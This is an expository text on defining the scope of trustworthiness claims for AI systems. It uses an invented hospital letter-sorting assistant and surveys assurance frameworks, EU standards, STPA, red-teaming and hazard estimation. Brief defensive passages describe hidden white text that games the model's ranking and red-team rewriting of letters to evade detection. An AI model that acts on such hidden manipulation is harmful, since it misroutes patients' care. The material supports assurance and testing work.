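Some philosophers would object to any claim that an AI system is trustworthy. In their view, only people and institutions can be trustworthy, because trust depends on the other party honouring a commitment or caring about our interests. Software can do neither, they would say, so it can only be reliable or unreliable.

The objection is also practical. If everyone calls the assistant trustworthy, a missed letter looks like the assistant's failure, and attention moves away from the managers and the supplier, who made the promises and can answer for them.

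The usual reply is that "trustworthy" can also mean that people have good grounds for relying on something, as it does in the two-part definition. People rely on bridges and medicines without thinking they have motives, and their grounds for relying on them can be good or bad. Anyone who dislikes the word could replace it with "fit to rely on for sorting letters", and the assessors would still need the same evidence.

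The two views differ when the supplier behaves badly but the product works. Suppose the supplier suspected that the assistant handled translated letters poorly and hid this from the hospital, but a thorough test later showed that the miss rate for those letters was within the limit. If trustworthiness means well-founded reliance, the assistant may pass. The objectors would say the supplier has failed whatever the miss rate. The results are reversed when the supplier is honest but the product is poor.

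The objectors' scope would therefore be the organisations' conduct: what the supplier and the hospital promised, whether they have the competence and incentives to keep those promises, and how they treat a patient who complains. They would use test results mainly as evidence of competence. Under the reliance view, the scope is the system's effects in stated conditions, and assessors make assumptions about the organisations' conduct, for example that the supplier will announce updates.

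The reliance view suits the hospital's main claim better, because a patient whose letter is in the wrong pile waits just as long whether or not the supplier was sincere. But the objectors are right that somebody has to answer for the assumptions, and the scope statement should name who is responsible for each one. Neither view supports a claim about the model alone, because a model does not make promises and patients rely on it only as part of a larger system.

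### The claim in the US defence framework

Kapusta and colleagues also make the system the subject. They give every AI system the same top-level claim: "while operating within its defined scope", it will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle". Nearly every phrase limits the claim or needs a decision:

- "Within its defined scope" makes the claim conditional. A supplier could therefore make its claim safer by narrowing the scope, for example to typed letters. The framework makes this harder by telling developers to include foreseeable misuse when they document the scope of operations.
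- "Intended outcomes" leaves open who intends them. The framework defines effectiveness by the system's goals and mission requirements, so a hospital that copied it could easily put the managers' wishes in place of the patients'.
- "Introducing" suggests a comparison with what came before. Staff miss 80 urgent letters a year, so an assistant that misses 40 may seem to introduce no risk. But if staff would have sorted 30 of those 40 correctly, 30 patients have a delay they would otherwise have escaped. The parties have to say whether they are comparing totals or individuals.
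- "Unacceptable" has no general level. Developers must set the criteria for each system.
- "Throughout its lifecycle" runs from design to disposal. It would cover copies of patients' letters that stayed on a supplier's server after the hospital had switched the assistant off.

The claim is that the system "will" do these things, with no probability attached. The framework allows for uncertainty in its definition of assurance, which requires only "sufficient confidence" in the claim.

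#### The three phases

In the first stage, preparation, developers start an assurance plan, describe why the system is needed, and document its design, expected use and stakeholders. They also document the AI components, how these interact with people and other systems, and who will be accountable. They then divide the top-level claim into smaller ones, decide what evidence each needs and who will review it, and write down how they will keep the assurance valid after release.

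This phase produces most of a scope statement. Under the framework, developers should revise the documents as the work proceeds. This is sensible but risky, because they can narrow the scope until it fits the results. The hospital should date each revision and record the reason.

In the second phase, establishing assurance, developers plan an assessment, carry it out, analyse the results and make improvements. They then check that they made each improvement properly and that it solved the problem. Suppose an early round at the example hospital shows that the scanner drops the second page of long letters. After the repair, the assessors would check that the scanner captures every page and that long urgent letters now reach the right pile.

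Assessment here includes surveys, inspections, audits and simulations as well as tests. Early rounds of assessment often explore what could go wrong, and later ones may try the system in realistic conditions. The phase ends when the stakeholders named in the plan accept the assurance case for the top-level claim.

The third phase, maintaining assurance, lasts as long as the system operates. Assurance then depends on the system staying within its scope, remaining effective and keeping its risks acceptable, so a scope statement has to specify when the claim lapses.

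Kapusta and colleagues only outline the steps and do not prescribe methods or roles. They say practical use will need more detail, with templates and examples to follow. They also expect the framework to speed up the fielding of new systems, but they report no project that has used it, so there is no evidence yet that it saves time or finds more faults. For now, it is more useful for checking that a plan has left nothing out.

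### A fault between two reviews

Kapusta and colleagues want one process to cover safety, security, law and performance because separate reviews can each pass a system with a serious fault. In their hypothetical example, a security team checks a robot's software for familiar weaknesses but doesn't consider the AI model's inputs, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither considers that an attacker could tamper with the sensor data or show the robot a pattern designed to confuse its model. The model could then misread the scene, and the robot could make a dangerous movement.

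The security team deals with attacks and the safety team with injuries, so when an attack causes an injury, each team could reasonably assume that the other was responsible for it. Sharing reports might not help much, because the teams may not recognise the same problem in each other's documents. Security specialists write about threats and exploits, while safety engineers write about hazards and mishaps.

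The hospital could make a similar mistake. Its IT staff might check that outsiders can't get into the assistant's server, while senior doctors test the assistant on genuine past letters. Neither group would try a letter containing white text that clerks can't see but the software reads. Someone could use such text to push a patient's letter up the ranking. Both groups would pass the assistant, and each would be correct within the scope of its own review.

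The scope statement should list both the parts and the connections between them, and name someone to examine each connection. Here, one person would be responsible for everything that can reach the model through a letter. Putting both teams under one manager would achieve little if they kept their old checklists.

### Setting the operating conditions

In automated driving, a system's "operational design domain" is the set of conditions, such as certain roads and weather, in which it can operate safely and effectively. Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024), in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying the same idea to other high-risk AI, to restrict its use and estimate the remaining risks. The paper predates the EU's adoption of the final AI Act, but the method does not depend on the Act's wording.

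*Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the British research network RAi UK and the European Trustworthy AI Association, treats trustworthiness as specific to a domain, so a system might merit trust in one domain and not in another. Any claim that a system is trustworthy also depends on assumptions about its training data. For example, if a hospital's assistant were trained only on letters written in the hospital's own language, a claim that it could be trusted with translated letters would assume that they are similar enough to the training letters.

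Restricting the conditions makes a claim easier to support, but someone still has to handle the excluded cases. Suppose 5% of the hospital's letters, or 2,000 a year, are handwritten, and the managers exclude them because the assistant reads handwriting badly. If the usual 2% are urgent, 40 urgent letters a year fall outside the claim. Clerks sort these by hand and miss 10%, or four. The assistant handles the other 760 urgent letters and may miss 5%, or 38.

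The hospital would then miss 42 urgent letters a year, over its target of 40, even though the assistant had met its own limit. To keep the total at 40, the assistant could miss no more than 36 of its 760, or about 4.7%. The managers therefore need a limit for the whole hospital as well as one for the assistant.

### A full scope and a model-only scope

The table gives a scope statement for the invented assistant beside one for the model alone. The managers have consulted representatives of ordinary patients and replaced the earlier limit of "no longer than now" with a small permitted delay.

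| Entry | System in use | Model only |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Version 1 of the assistant: scanner, model, cut-off score, screen, the clerks who act on its marks, the connections between them, and any copies the supplier holds | Version 1 of the model |
| Intended use | Trained clerks sort family doctors' letters by urgency; nobody uses the marks to choose treatment | Scoring the urgency of a text |
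| Operating conditions | Typed letters, including translations, with every page scanned; clerks sort all others by hand | Complete typed text |
| Stakeholders | Urgent patients, ordinary patients, patients who need an interpreter, family doctors, clerks, specialists, managers, supplier | Supplier and managers |
| Desired outcomes | Urgent patients see a specialist sooner; fewer urgent letters go astray; sorting takes one day | None, only an output: accurate scores |
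| Effects examined | Misses by group, changes in doctors' wording, clerks' loss of practice, leaks, waits for ordinary patients, and anything else the search finds | Misses in the test |
| Effects excluded | Quality of later treatment, because the assistant does not influence it; clerks' job losses, because the hospital negotiates these separately with staff; energy used to train the model, because the supplier has no figures | No list |
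| Thresholds for misses | At most 5% of urgent letters, overall and for patients who need an interpreter; at most 40 a year across the hospital, including hand-sorted letters | At most 5% of urgent letters in the test |
| Other thresholds | Ordinary patients wait at most one day longer on average; false alarms make up no larger a share of urgent marks than in the pre-release test; clerks miss at most 10% when sorting a sample by hand; no letter leaves the hospital's systems except as the contract allows; a clerk reads within a day any letter that a patient or doctor asks about | None |
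| Evidence | A test on letters that senior doctors have judged afresh, with results by group; a trial with clerks; a record of the search for other effects; a comparison of waits between clinics that get the assistant first and the rest | A test on past letters |
| Assumptions | Specialists have free appointments (managers answer for this); the supplier announces every update (supplier); new letters resemble those in the test (senior doctors) | New letters resemble those in the test |
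| Expiry | 12 months after release, or earlier if the version, the letter template or the range of languages changes | No date |

The comparison between clinics can't begin until some of them are using the assistant. On the release date, the claim about earlier appointments is therefore a forecast, and the managers should describe it as one.

Exclusions need the most scrutiny because they are the easiest way to remove an awkward effect from the scope. The reason for an exclusion is adequate if someone affected could check it. It is easy to confirm that the assistant plays no part in later treatment. The case for excluding job losses is weaker, since the assistant would cause them and the clerks have reason to object. That exclusion is defensible only if the negotiations take place. Even then, the hospital should mention it wherever it publishes the claim, so that no one takes "trustworthy"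 to cover the clerks' jobs. The hospital also has reason to ask the supplier again for energy figures when the contract comes up for renewal, because their absence does not show that the effect is small.

#### What the model-only scope misses

An assessor who followed the right-hand column exactly could pass the model and never learn any of the following:

- The scanner drops pages, so the model receives incomplete letters.
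- Clerks file letters without looking at the marks.
- Nearly all the misses concern patients who need an interpreter. The test could reveal this, but nothing in the scope tells the assessor to separate the results.
- Family doctors change their wording once they learn what the assistant ranks highly.
- Copies of letters go to the supplier.
- Clerks can no longer sort letters well by hand when the assistant breaks down.
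- Specialists have no free appointments, so correct sorting does not shorten anyone's wait.
- The supplier changes the cut-off score and leaves the model as it was. The model's version number stays the same, but the assistant marks different letters as urgent.

According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, an evaluation of a model leaves out who uses the system, under what conditions, for what purpose and with what oversight, and which people it affects. All of these help determine the risks and benefits.

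A model-only test is still useful. It is easy to repeat after each update, and a supplier with 50 customers can't run a full assessment at every one of them. If the model failed on complete typed letters, the hospital would also avoid paying for a trial. But it is a mistake to present the result as a claim about the assistant, for example by advertising "95% accuracy in hospitals" when the test wasn't run in a hospital.

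### Models without a fixed use

Suppose the supplier had built the assistant on a general-purpose model that other customers use to write code or summarise contracts. Someone writing a scope statement for that model would be unable to continue at the second row of the table, because without a particular intended use there are no particular outcomes, stakeholders or operating conditions from which to derive thresholds.

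RAi UK contrasts large language models with older machine learning systems, for which engineers have made real progress by specifying operating limits. Large language models have so many possible uses, many of them unpredictable, that it is hard to keep up by certifying one domain at a time. Customers also deploy these models outside the conditions their developers intended. The hospital might not even be able to find out whether the training data included any translated medical letters.

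The most practical approach is to scope the application and treat the model as one component of it. If the supplier fixes the model's version and restricts it to scoring letters, the table above applies almost unchanged. This stops working if clerks can also type questions to the model, because someone will eventually ask it to draft a reply to a patient. The managers would have to remove that function or write a separate scope for it. They would still depend on the model's developer for information. RAi UK warns that transparency and liability become harder to establish when several organisations supply the parts of a system.

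*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes dividing the work between two layers of standards. General standards would specify test methods and kinds of evidence for all AI systems. Sector profiles would add the thresholds, since a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. In the paper's example, a profile for clinical triage would set a minimum sensitivity (the share of urgent cases the system recognises) and a minimum specificity (the share of non-urgent cases it correctly leaves alone). It would also require the system's stated confidence to be accurate for different groups of patients. A hospital could then reuse the general tests without having to set its own limits, but only once somebody had written the profile.

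Bisconti and Galisai also suggest that providers publish a statement of evaluation scope, listing the functions they have tested, the interactions they have not, and a schedule for further testing. The statement could not cover every use of a general-purpose model, but it would discourage customers from assuming that the provider had tested uses it did not list. The hospital, for example, could check whether the provider had tested the system on medical letters. Where nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai propose that providers release a system in stages, with safeguards and monitoring.

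General-purpose models could also be judged by qualities that matter in almost any use. RAi UK suggests that trustworthy AI may have to include well-calibrated confidence, the avoidance of deception and consistent behaviour over time. These qualities would help the hospital, but it would still need its own limits, because a model could report its uncertainty accurately and still miss too many urgent letters.

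The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament, the European Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models by October 2026. Following the code does not give a developer the legal advantage that following such a standard would.

### European harmonised standards

The AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to keep the remaining risk acceptable, but an assessor can't check this duty without a defined scope, including which documents to ask for and which tests to repeat. Harmonised standards should supply those details.

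The European Commission requests a standard, and a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC drafts it. National bodies then comment on the draft and normally vote on it. If the Commission finds that the result reflects the law, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system that complies with the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proving non-compliance to the authorities.

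Bisconti and Galisai describe how the drafters make a duty checkable by breaking it down into tasks, documents and tests. The drafters also choose each verb carefully, using "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility. An annex links the clauses to the articles of the law they support. Vague links weaken the presumption and make disputes more likely.

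CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows what this could mean for Article 9. It has separate clauses on intended purpose, foreseeable misuse, hazards, test plans, risk controls and the overall remaining risk. An assessor could ask the hospital's supplier for a record for each. The draft also requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but does not specify acceptable levels. An assessor could therefore easily fault a supplier that had set no limit on missed letters. If the supplier had set a limit of 15%, the assessor would have to examine the reasons for it.

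The draft's scope is narrower than the hospital's. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and includes damage to property or the environment only where that could affect one of these three. It is not intended for risks that organisations face. A supplier could follow the whole draft without showing that any patient saw a specialist sooner.

#### What exists so far

The Commission made its request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) described a temporary shortcut. If the consultation on a draft is positive, the two bodies can skip the final vote, publish the standard and deal with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but a published standard may contain faults that commenters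 have already pointed out. A contract that cites a standard should therefore state the edition.

The one harmonised standard so far, EN 18286 on quality management, covers one of the ten areas in the Commission's request. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it with the words "This standard changes everything". That overstates its scope, because the standard mainly supports Article 17, on providers' quality management systems. It therefore concerns the organisation and creates no presumption about the assistant's miss rate or remaining risks.

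An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is no substitute for the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires. The European Commission considers that the standard's goals and definitions do not match that system, so it requested a new one.

A supplier might also point to another published European standard on AI. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published standards from the joint committee, including one on the competences of professional AI ethicists, and 35 in development. Publication alone does not give a standard legal effect under the Act, so the hospital should check whether the Official Journal cites it.

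The risk management standard, which matters most for the hospital's thresholds, is still a draft. Germany's public consultation on it ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). Later that month, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how such standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The draft carries a notice that it may change and that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard. If a supplier claims to comply with "the European standard for AI risk", the hospital should ask for the test plan, acceptance criteria and results.

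## Searching for undesirable implications before release

The scope statement for the invented assistant includes "anything else the search finds" among the effects to examine, so the managers must organise a search. The quality of that search will also matter if someone later asks whether an effect missing from the register was reasonably foreseeable. Four methods suit the search: analysing how people and machines control the system, assessing its impact on each group of people, trying to make it go wrong, and consulting the people it will affect.

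### System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)

STPA is a way of finding hazards by asking how each decision in a system could lead to a loss. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes a fault that a list of breakable parts would not explain. Pilots kept breaking the brake pedals in a flight simulator but not in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software left this movement out, so the pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The problem was the missing feedback, and stronger pedals would have hidden it.

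The method has four steps:

1. Agree on the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions and what information comes back.
3. Ask how each instruction, or "control action", could lead to a hazard.
4. Work out why that might happen, and write requirements to prevent it.

A loss can involve anything a stakeholder values, and *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on the assurance of AI ethics, includes loss of fairness. For the invented hospital, suppose the losses are that a patient's illness worsens during a wait (L1) and that one group gets worse care than others (L2). Two hazards could lead to them: an urgent patient is not offered an urgent appointment (H1, leading to L1 or L2), and urgent appointments go to patients who do not need them (H2, leading to L1).

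Hazards should describe the whole system. "The scanner drops a page" is a cause, and listing it as a hazard would distract from the other ways a letter can get lost.

In words, the hospital's control structure might look like this:

- The managers set the cut-off score and the clerks' instructions. They receive figures on how long sorting takes.
- The supplier issues new versions of the assistant and receives fault reports.
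- The assistant marks each letter as urgent or ordinary. It receives only the scanned text.
- The clerks accept or change the mark and put the letter in a pile. They do not learn whether an ordinary letter later proved urgent.
- The booking staff work through the piles and offer appointments. They can see which appointments are free.

Two gaps are visible before any testing: the assistant receives no information that would show a page is missing, and nothing alerts the clerks when an urgent letter is in the ordinary pile.

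In this example, the third step applies four types of unsafe control action to "mark letter as urgent". Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, breaks each statement of an unsafe control action into the controller, the type, the action and the context. The context is essential because marking a letter as urgent is often right.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The assistant does not mark a letter as urgent when the patient's case is urgent | H1 |
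| Provided | The assistant marks a letter as urgent when the case is ordinary and few urgent appointments are left | H2 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant marks a letter as urgent after the booking staff have given away the week's urgent appointments | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The urgent mark disappears before the booking staff have offered an appointment | H1 |

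The handbook reserves the fourth type for actions that continue over time. That type applies here only because the mark has to last until the booking staff act on it.

In the fourth step, the analysts look for causes. The assistant might fail to mark an urgent letter because the scanner dropped the page with the crucial sentence. A mark might disappear because the assistant restarted overnight after an update. These scenarios lead to two requirements:

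- The assistant must not mark a letter until it has confirmed that every page is present, and must send any letter it cannot confirm to a clerk.
- An urgent mark must stay on a letter until the booking staff have offered an appointment or a doctor has removed the mark.

The analysts should also consider correct actions that nobody follows, such as an urgent mark on a letter that a clerk files without looking.

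STPA is good at exposing faults in how parts interact, even when each part works as specified. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes it can help to anticipate. STPA is less useful for purely physical relationships, such as how a fire spreads, and does not estimate how often anything will happen. It also depends on the losses agreed at the start. If nobody mentions the clerks' loss of practice then, the later steps are unlikely to reveal it.

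The search need not take many people or much time. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies start with one or two people and a single threat. Someone who already works in system safety could learn enough about the method within a few weeks.

### Impact assessment

An impact assessment starts from people instead of control. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), numbered ISO/IEC 42005, is a guide to assessing how AI systems may affect individuals, groups and society. In ISO's final draft of January 2025, the work runs roughly as follows:

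1. Decide when an assessment is necessary, what it will cover and who is responsible for it.
2. Describe the system, its data, its intended and unintended uses, and the setting in which people will use it.
3. List the people it affects directly and anyone else with an interest in it.
4. Record the benefits and harms for each group, including those from failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse.
5. Plan measures in response, have someone approve the result, and keep it under review.

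The organisation should also reassess the system before it makes a significant change, for example to the data or the users.

At the hospital, the second step alone could reveal the problem with translated letters, because the published ISO text has a heading for "geographical area and languages". The fourth step should identify effects that occur without a malfunction, such as longer waits for ordinary patients. But an assessor could fill in every heading without noticing that an overnight restart erases the marks, because nothing in the list involves tracing a letter from one person to the next.

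The result depends heavily on who does the assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) contrasts two public-sector processes. In Canada, the project team decides which risks matter most, using an online questionnaire with 48 questions on risk and 33 on ways to reduce it. In a process for the UK's National Health Service, a panel of patients, doctors and nurses helps decide.

Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024) warn in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* that organisations may treat risk assessment as a compliance exercise for a single expert, which makes them more likely to miss hazards. They add that systems classed as low-risk may get too little attention. The ISO draft carries this risk because it suggests that organisations can use a brief assessment to decide whether they need a full one. Someone who thought of the assistant as a filing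 tool might stop at the brief assessment.

### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, people try to make a system fail. They choose an aim, try inputs that might achieve it, and use the results to adjust the next attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers this adaptability a key advantage over fixed benchmarks.

For the invented assistant, one tester might try to get an ordinary letter into the urgent pile, while another might try to make an urgent letter look ordinary without changing its medical content. The second tester could use a language model to rewrite each of 50 urgent letters in 20 ways, for example by using different abbreviations or by translating the letter into another language and back. Doctors would check that the rewritten letters were still urgent, and the testers would look for patterns among those the assistant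 marked as ordinary. This produces 1,000 letters with little effort, but they all reflect how the language model writes and translates, so they may not include mistakes that a human translator would make.

Adversarial testing is good at finding weaknesses that somebody could exploit, and each one it finds comes with an example that engineers can reproduce or at least study. It tends to miss slow effects, such as clerks losing skill after a year without practice, because they take longer to develop than a test lasts.

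Testing can also be too narrow. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), many approaches concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it, and most testing is only in English. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, reports that teams defending a system sometimes see the list of risk categories in advance and strengthen the system against those categories. Testers who use the list then find fewer problems, even if the system is no safer against other risks.

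*Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that another round of red-teaming may not widen the coverage if the organisation assembles the team in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that the team's members, instructions, tools and number of attempts all influence the results, and that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. The hospital should therefore record these details along with the findings, because a report that the red team found nothing could describe two engineers working for an hour or ten specialists working for a month.

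### Consulting the people affected

People who will live with a system know things about its setting that its builders do not. But *Organization Matters* found that testers rarely develop their strategies with users or other stakeholders. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues for involving the public in testing because the aim is to cover all the harms a system might cause.

The hospital could hold separate meetings for patients, clerks and family doctors, with interpreters where necessary. The organisers would show what happens to a letter from arrival to appointment, ask what has gone wrong before, and then what might go wrong with the assistant. They would add each answer to the register, or record why they left it out, and report back to the people who gave it. Following one letter would probably produce more useful answers than a general question such as "Do you have concerns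 about AI?"

A patient who needs an interpreter might explain that the hospital phones her about urgent appointments in a language she doesn't understand, so she would miss the appointment even if the assistant marked her letter correctly. An engineer testing the assistant would have no reason to check for that.

Consultation is less likely to reveal technical faults or effects outside anyone's experience. People who attend a meeting may also differ from those who don't, and they may hesitate to criticise a service they depend on. The managers could partly correct for this by phoning some patients who did not attend.

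### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, builds a whole safety process around moving hazards from the unknown to the known. It concerns vehicles that can be dangerous without a breakdown, for example because an automatic braking system mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups:

| | Known | Unknown |
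|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | The vehicle handles the scenario safely, and its developers know this | The vehicle would handle it safely, but nobody has considered it |
| Hazardous | Developers know that the vehicle may behave dangerously | The vehicle may behave dangerously, and nobody has considered it |

Developers address known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle may operate, and then testing the result. To find unknown ones, they need tests that can reveal scenarios they didn't anticipate, such as long drives on varied roads or simulations with random combinations of weather and traffic. Each hazardous scenario they discover leaves fewer unknown. They aim to make the remaining risk acceptably small rather than to find every hazardous scenario.

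The hospital could do something similar by running the assistant on last year's 40,000 letters without acting on its marks. Senior doctors would read the letters that the assistant and the staff had sorted differently, and look for kinds of letter that nobody had thought to test. They would also need to read a random sample of the rest, because the assistant and the staff may have made the same mistakes.

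The scheme works better for events than for gradual changes. Testers can come across a letter with a missing page, but before release they can't observe family doctors learning which phrases the assistant ranks highly. Testers also can't tell from the number of surprises how large the unknown group was to begin with.

### How well reviewers foresee harm

Some of the most informative evidence comes from hospital research that does not concern AI. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared two teams at a London service for patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each team had three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer. Both worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks but used different methods, one for two hours and the other for six.

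The first team found 61 risks and the second found 72. Fewer than half of the risks on either list appeared on the other, even counting partial matches. None of the 12 risks that the second team rated most serious had a full match in the first team's list. The study was too small to separate the effect of the method from that of the people or the time they had.

Both teams also largely overlooked communication between the service and others such as family doctors, which earlier investigations had identified as one of the most serious problems. The diagram showed only tasks under the service's control. One team asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it did not fit the procedure. Neither team mentioned the safe handling of needles, although the clinics took blood samples.

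In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) compared recorded incidents with two teams' lists of what could go wrong with two antibiotics. The teams worked at hospitals in one English NHS trust. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident in the records. All 22 had happened before the teams finished their reviews, so the comparison tested how well the lists covered past incidents, and forecasts of future incidents might have done worse.

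The evidence on STPA is mixed. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) found that STPA identified the most risks of three methods, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The study checked the consistency of each analyst's own results but did not test whether separate teams agreed.

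*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared four methods against a benchmark analysis and found that STPA had the highest hit rate. However, only one analyst used each method, so the difference may be due to the analysts rather than the methods. *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* (Dallat, Salmon and Goode) found high validity for a different method after pooling several participants' analyses. This supports having people work separately and then combining their lists.

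#### Evidence from AI incidents

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,863 distinct risks from model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, with 967 risks named by researchers and 869 real incidents that became public. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents, but both developers and researchers gave them relatively little attention. Many developers had hardly searched for risks. Of the 64,116 model cards with a section on risk, 96% had text that exactly duplicated another card's.

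*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the US securities filings of companies that provided or used the systems. In 44.8% of cases, a company involved had disclosed that type of risk to investors before the incident. The share was 62% for system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 1% for harms to society, such as disinformation. When the researchers randomly reassigned the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year, the share for harms to society was 29%, so chance does not explain the gap.

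These figures measure what companies disclosed, which is only a proxy for what they foresaw. A company may foresee a harm to other people and leave it out because it poses no financial risk to investors. It may also get credit for a vague warning, since almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. Still, companies that only used a system had disclosed the type of risk in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for those that provided it, so a hospital that buys an assistant should ask for the supplier's list of risks and the incidents other customers have reported.

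Developers can also use past incidents to think about what might go wrong with a new product. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that ranks 2,034 AI incidents by their relevance to the product and drafts scenarios from the closest ones. In a study of 21 people familiar with AI, participants' accounts suggested that they considered a broader range of risks when they used the tool. A language model acting as judge rated the tool's choice of incidents above a generic alternative in 86.2% of comparisons. The study did not test whether anyone predicted a harm that later occurred.

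None of these studies compared developers' pre-release reviews of an AI system with the harms that appeared after release. They therefore provide little evidence on what matters most to the managers, which is whether such reviews identify those harms. They do give the managers good reason to distrust a single team's list and to check what a shared diagram or template leaves out.

### Estimating what remains

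If two teams search separately for undesirable implications, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many both have missed. Ecologists use the same approach, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one team at the invented hospital finds 20 hazards and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, its 15 would be half of the total, which would be 30:

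*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of hazards the two teams found, *m* is the number both teams found, and *N* is the estimated total. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different hazards, so about five remain unfound.

The estimate is uncertain even if its assumptions hold, because the numbers are so small. A version that corrects for small samples, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, gives 29.5. An approximate 95% interval for the total runs from the 25 hazards already found to about 36, which leaves between 0 and about 11 unfound.

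The result also depends on what counts as the same risk. Potts and colleagues' two raters at first agreed only moderately about which risks matched, and had to add a category for partial matches. The researchers counted each partial match as half and used the corrected formula to estimate that the warfarin service had 190 risks. The two teams had together found about 110 of these, leaving about 80 that neither had found.

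#### Why similar teams make the figure too low

The calculation assumes that a hazard one team found is no more likely than any other to be on the second team's list. Teams that think alike break this assumption because they notice the same obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure ones. This increases the overlap between their lists and lowers the estimate.

Suppose the hospital actually has 45 hazards, of which engineers could notice 30 and only patients or booking staff would think of the other 15. If both teams consist of engineers, they might find 20 and 15 of the first 30, with 10 in common. The formula again gives 30, which counts only the hazards engineers could notice. The teams have found 25 different hazards, so 20 remain unfound, rather than the five the formula implies.

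Sharing ideas has a similar effect. If the teams talked to each other and their overlap rose from 10 to 12 while their totals stayed the same, the estimate would fall to 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. They would have found 23 different hazards instead of 25, but the search would look more complete because only two hazards would seem to remain instead of five.

The warfarin study probably has this bias too. Both teams worked from a diagram that left out communication with other services, so even 190 may be too low.

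Deliberately choosing teams with different backgrounds can instead make the estimate too high. If an engineering team and a patient team had only five hazards in common, the formula would give 60, which might be far too many. An overestimate is safer than an underestimate for deciding when to stop, because it leads to more searching.

### When to stop searching

Potts and colleagues leave open how much risk analysis is enough. No formula can settle the matter, but the managers can set conditions before the search begins, so that they don't stop merely because the release date has arrived. They could stop when all of these are true:

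- The searchers have used all four methods, covered every part and connection in the scope statement, and consulted every group of stakeholders.
- The estimated number of unfound hazards is no higher than a limit the managers set in advance. They treat the estimate as a minimum if the teams were similar.
- A fresh team with a different background has found no new hazard that would exceed an acceptance threshold or require a change to the design.

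Suppose the limit is five. After the first two teams, the hospital just meets it. The managers then bring in a patient, an interpreter, a family doctor and a member of the booking staff, none of whom have seen the earlier lists. They find 12 hazards, six of them new. This brings the total to 31, more than the formula's estimate of 30 for the whole hospital. One of the six is the phone call in a language the patient doesn't understand, which could leave an urgent patient without treatment. The search therefore fails the third condition. The managers have to arrange for interpreters to make those calls, then ask another fresh team to look again.

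If time or money runs out first, the managers can still narrow the release. They might let the assistant sort most typed letters while clerks keep sorting translated ones by hand. The register should then record which conditions the search did not meet, so that nobody later assumes the search ended because no hazards remained.

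## How far test results can show that nothing was missed

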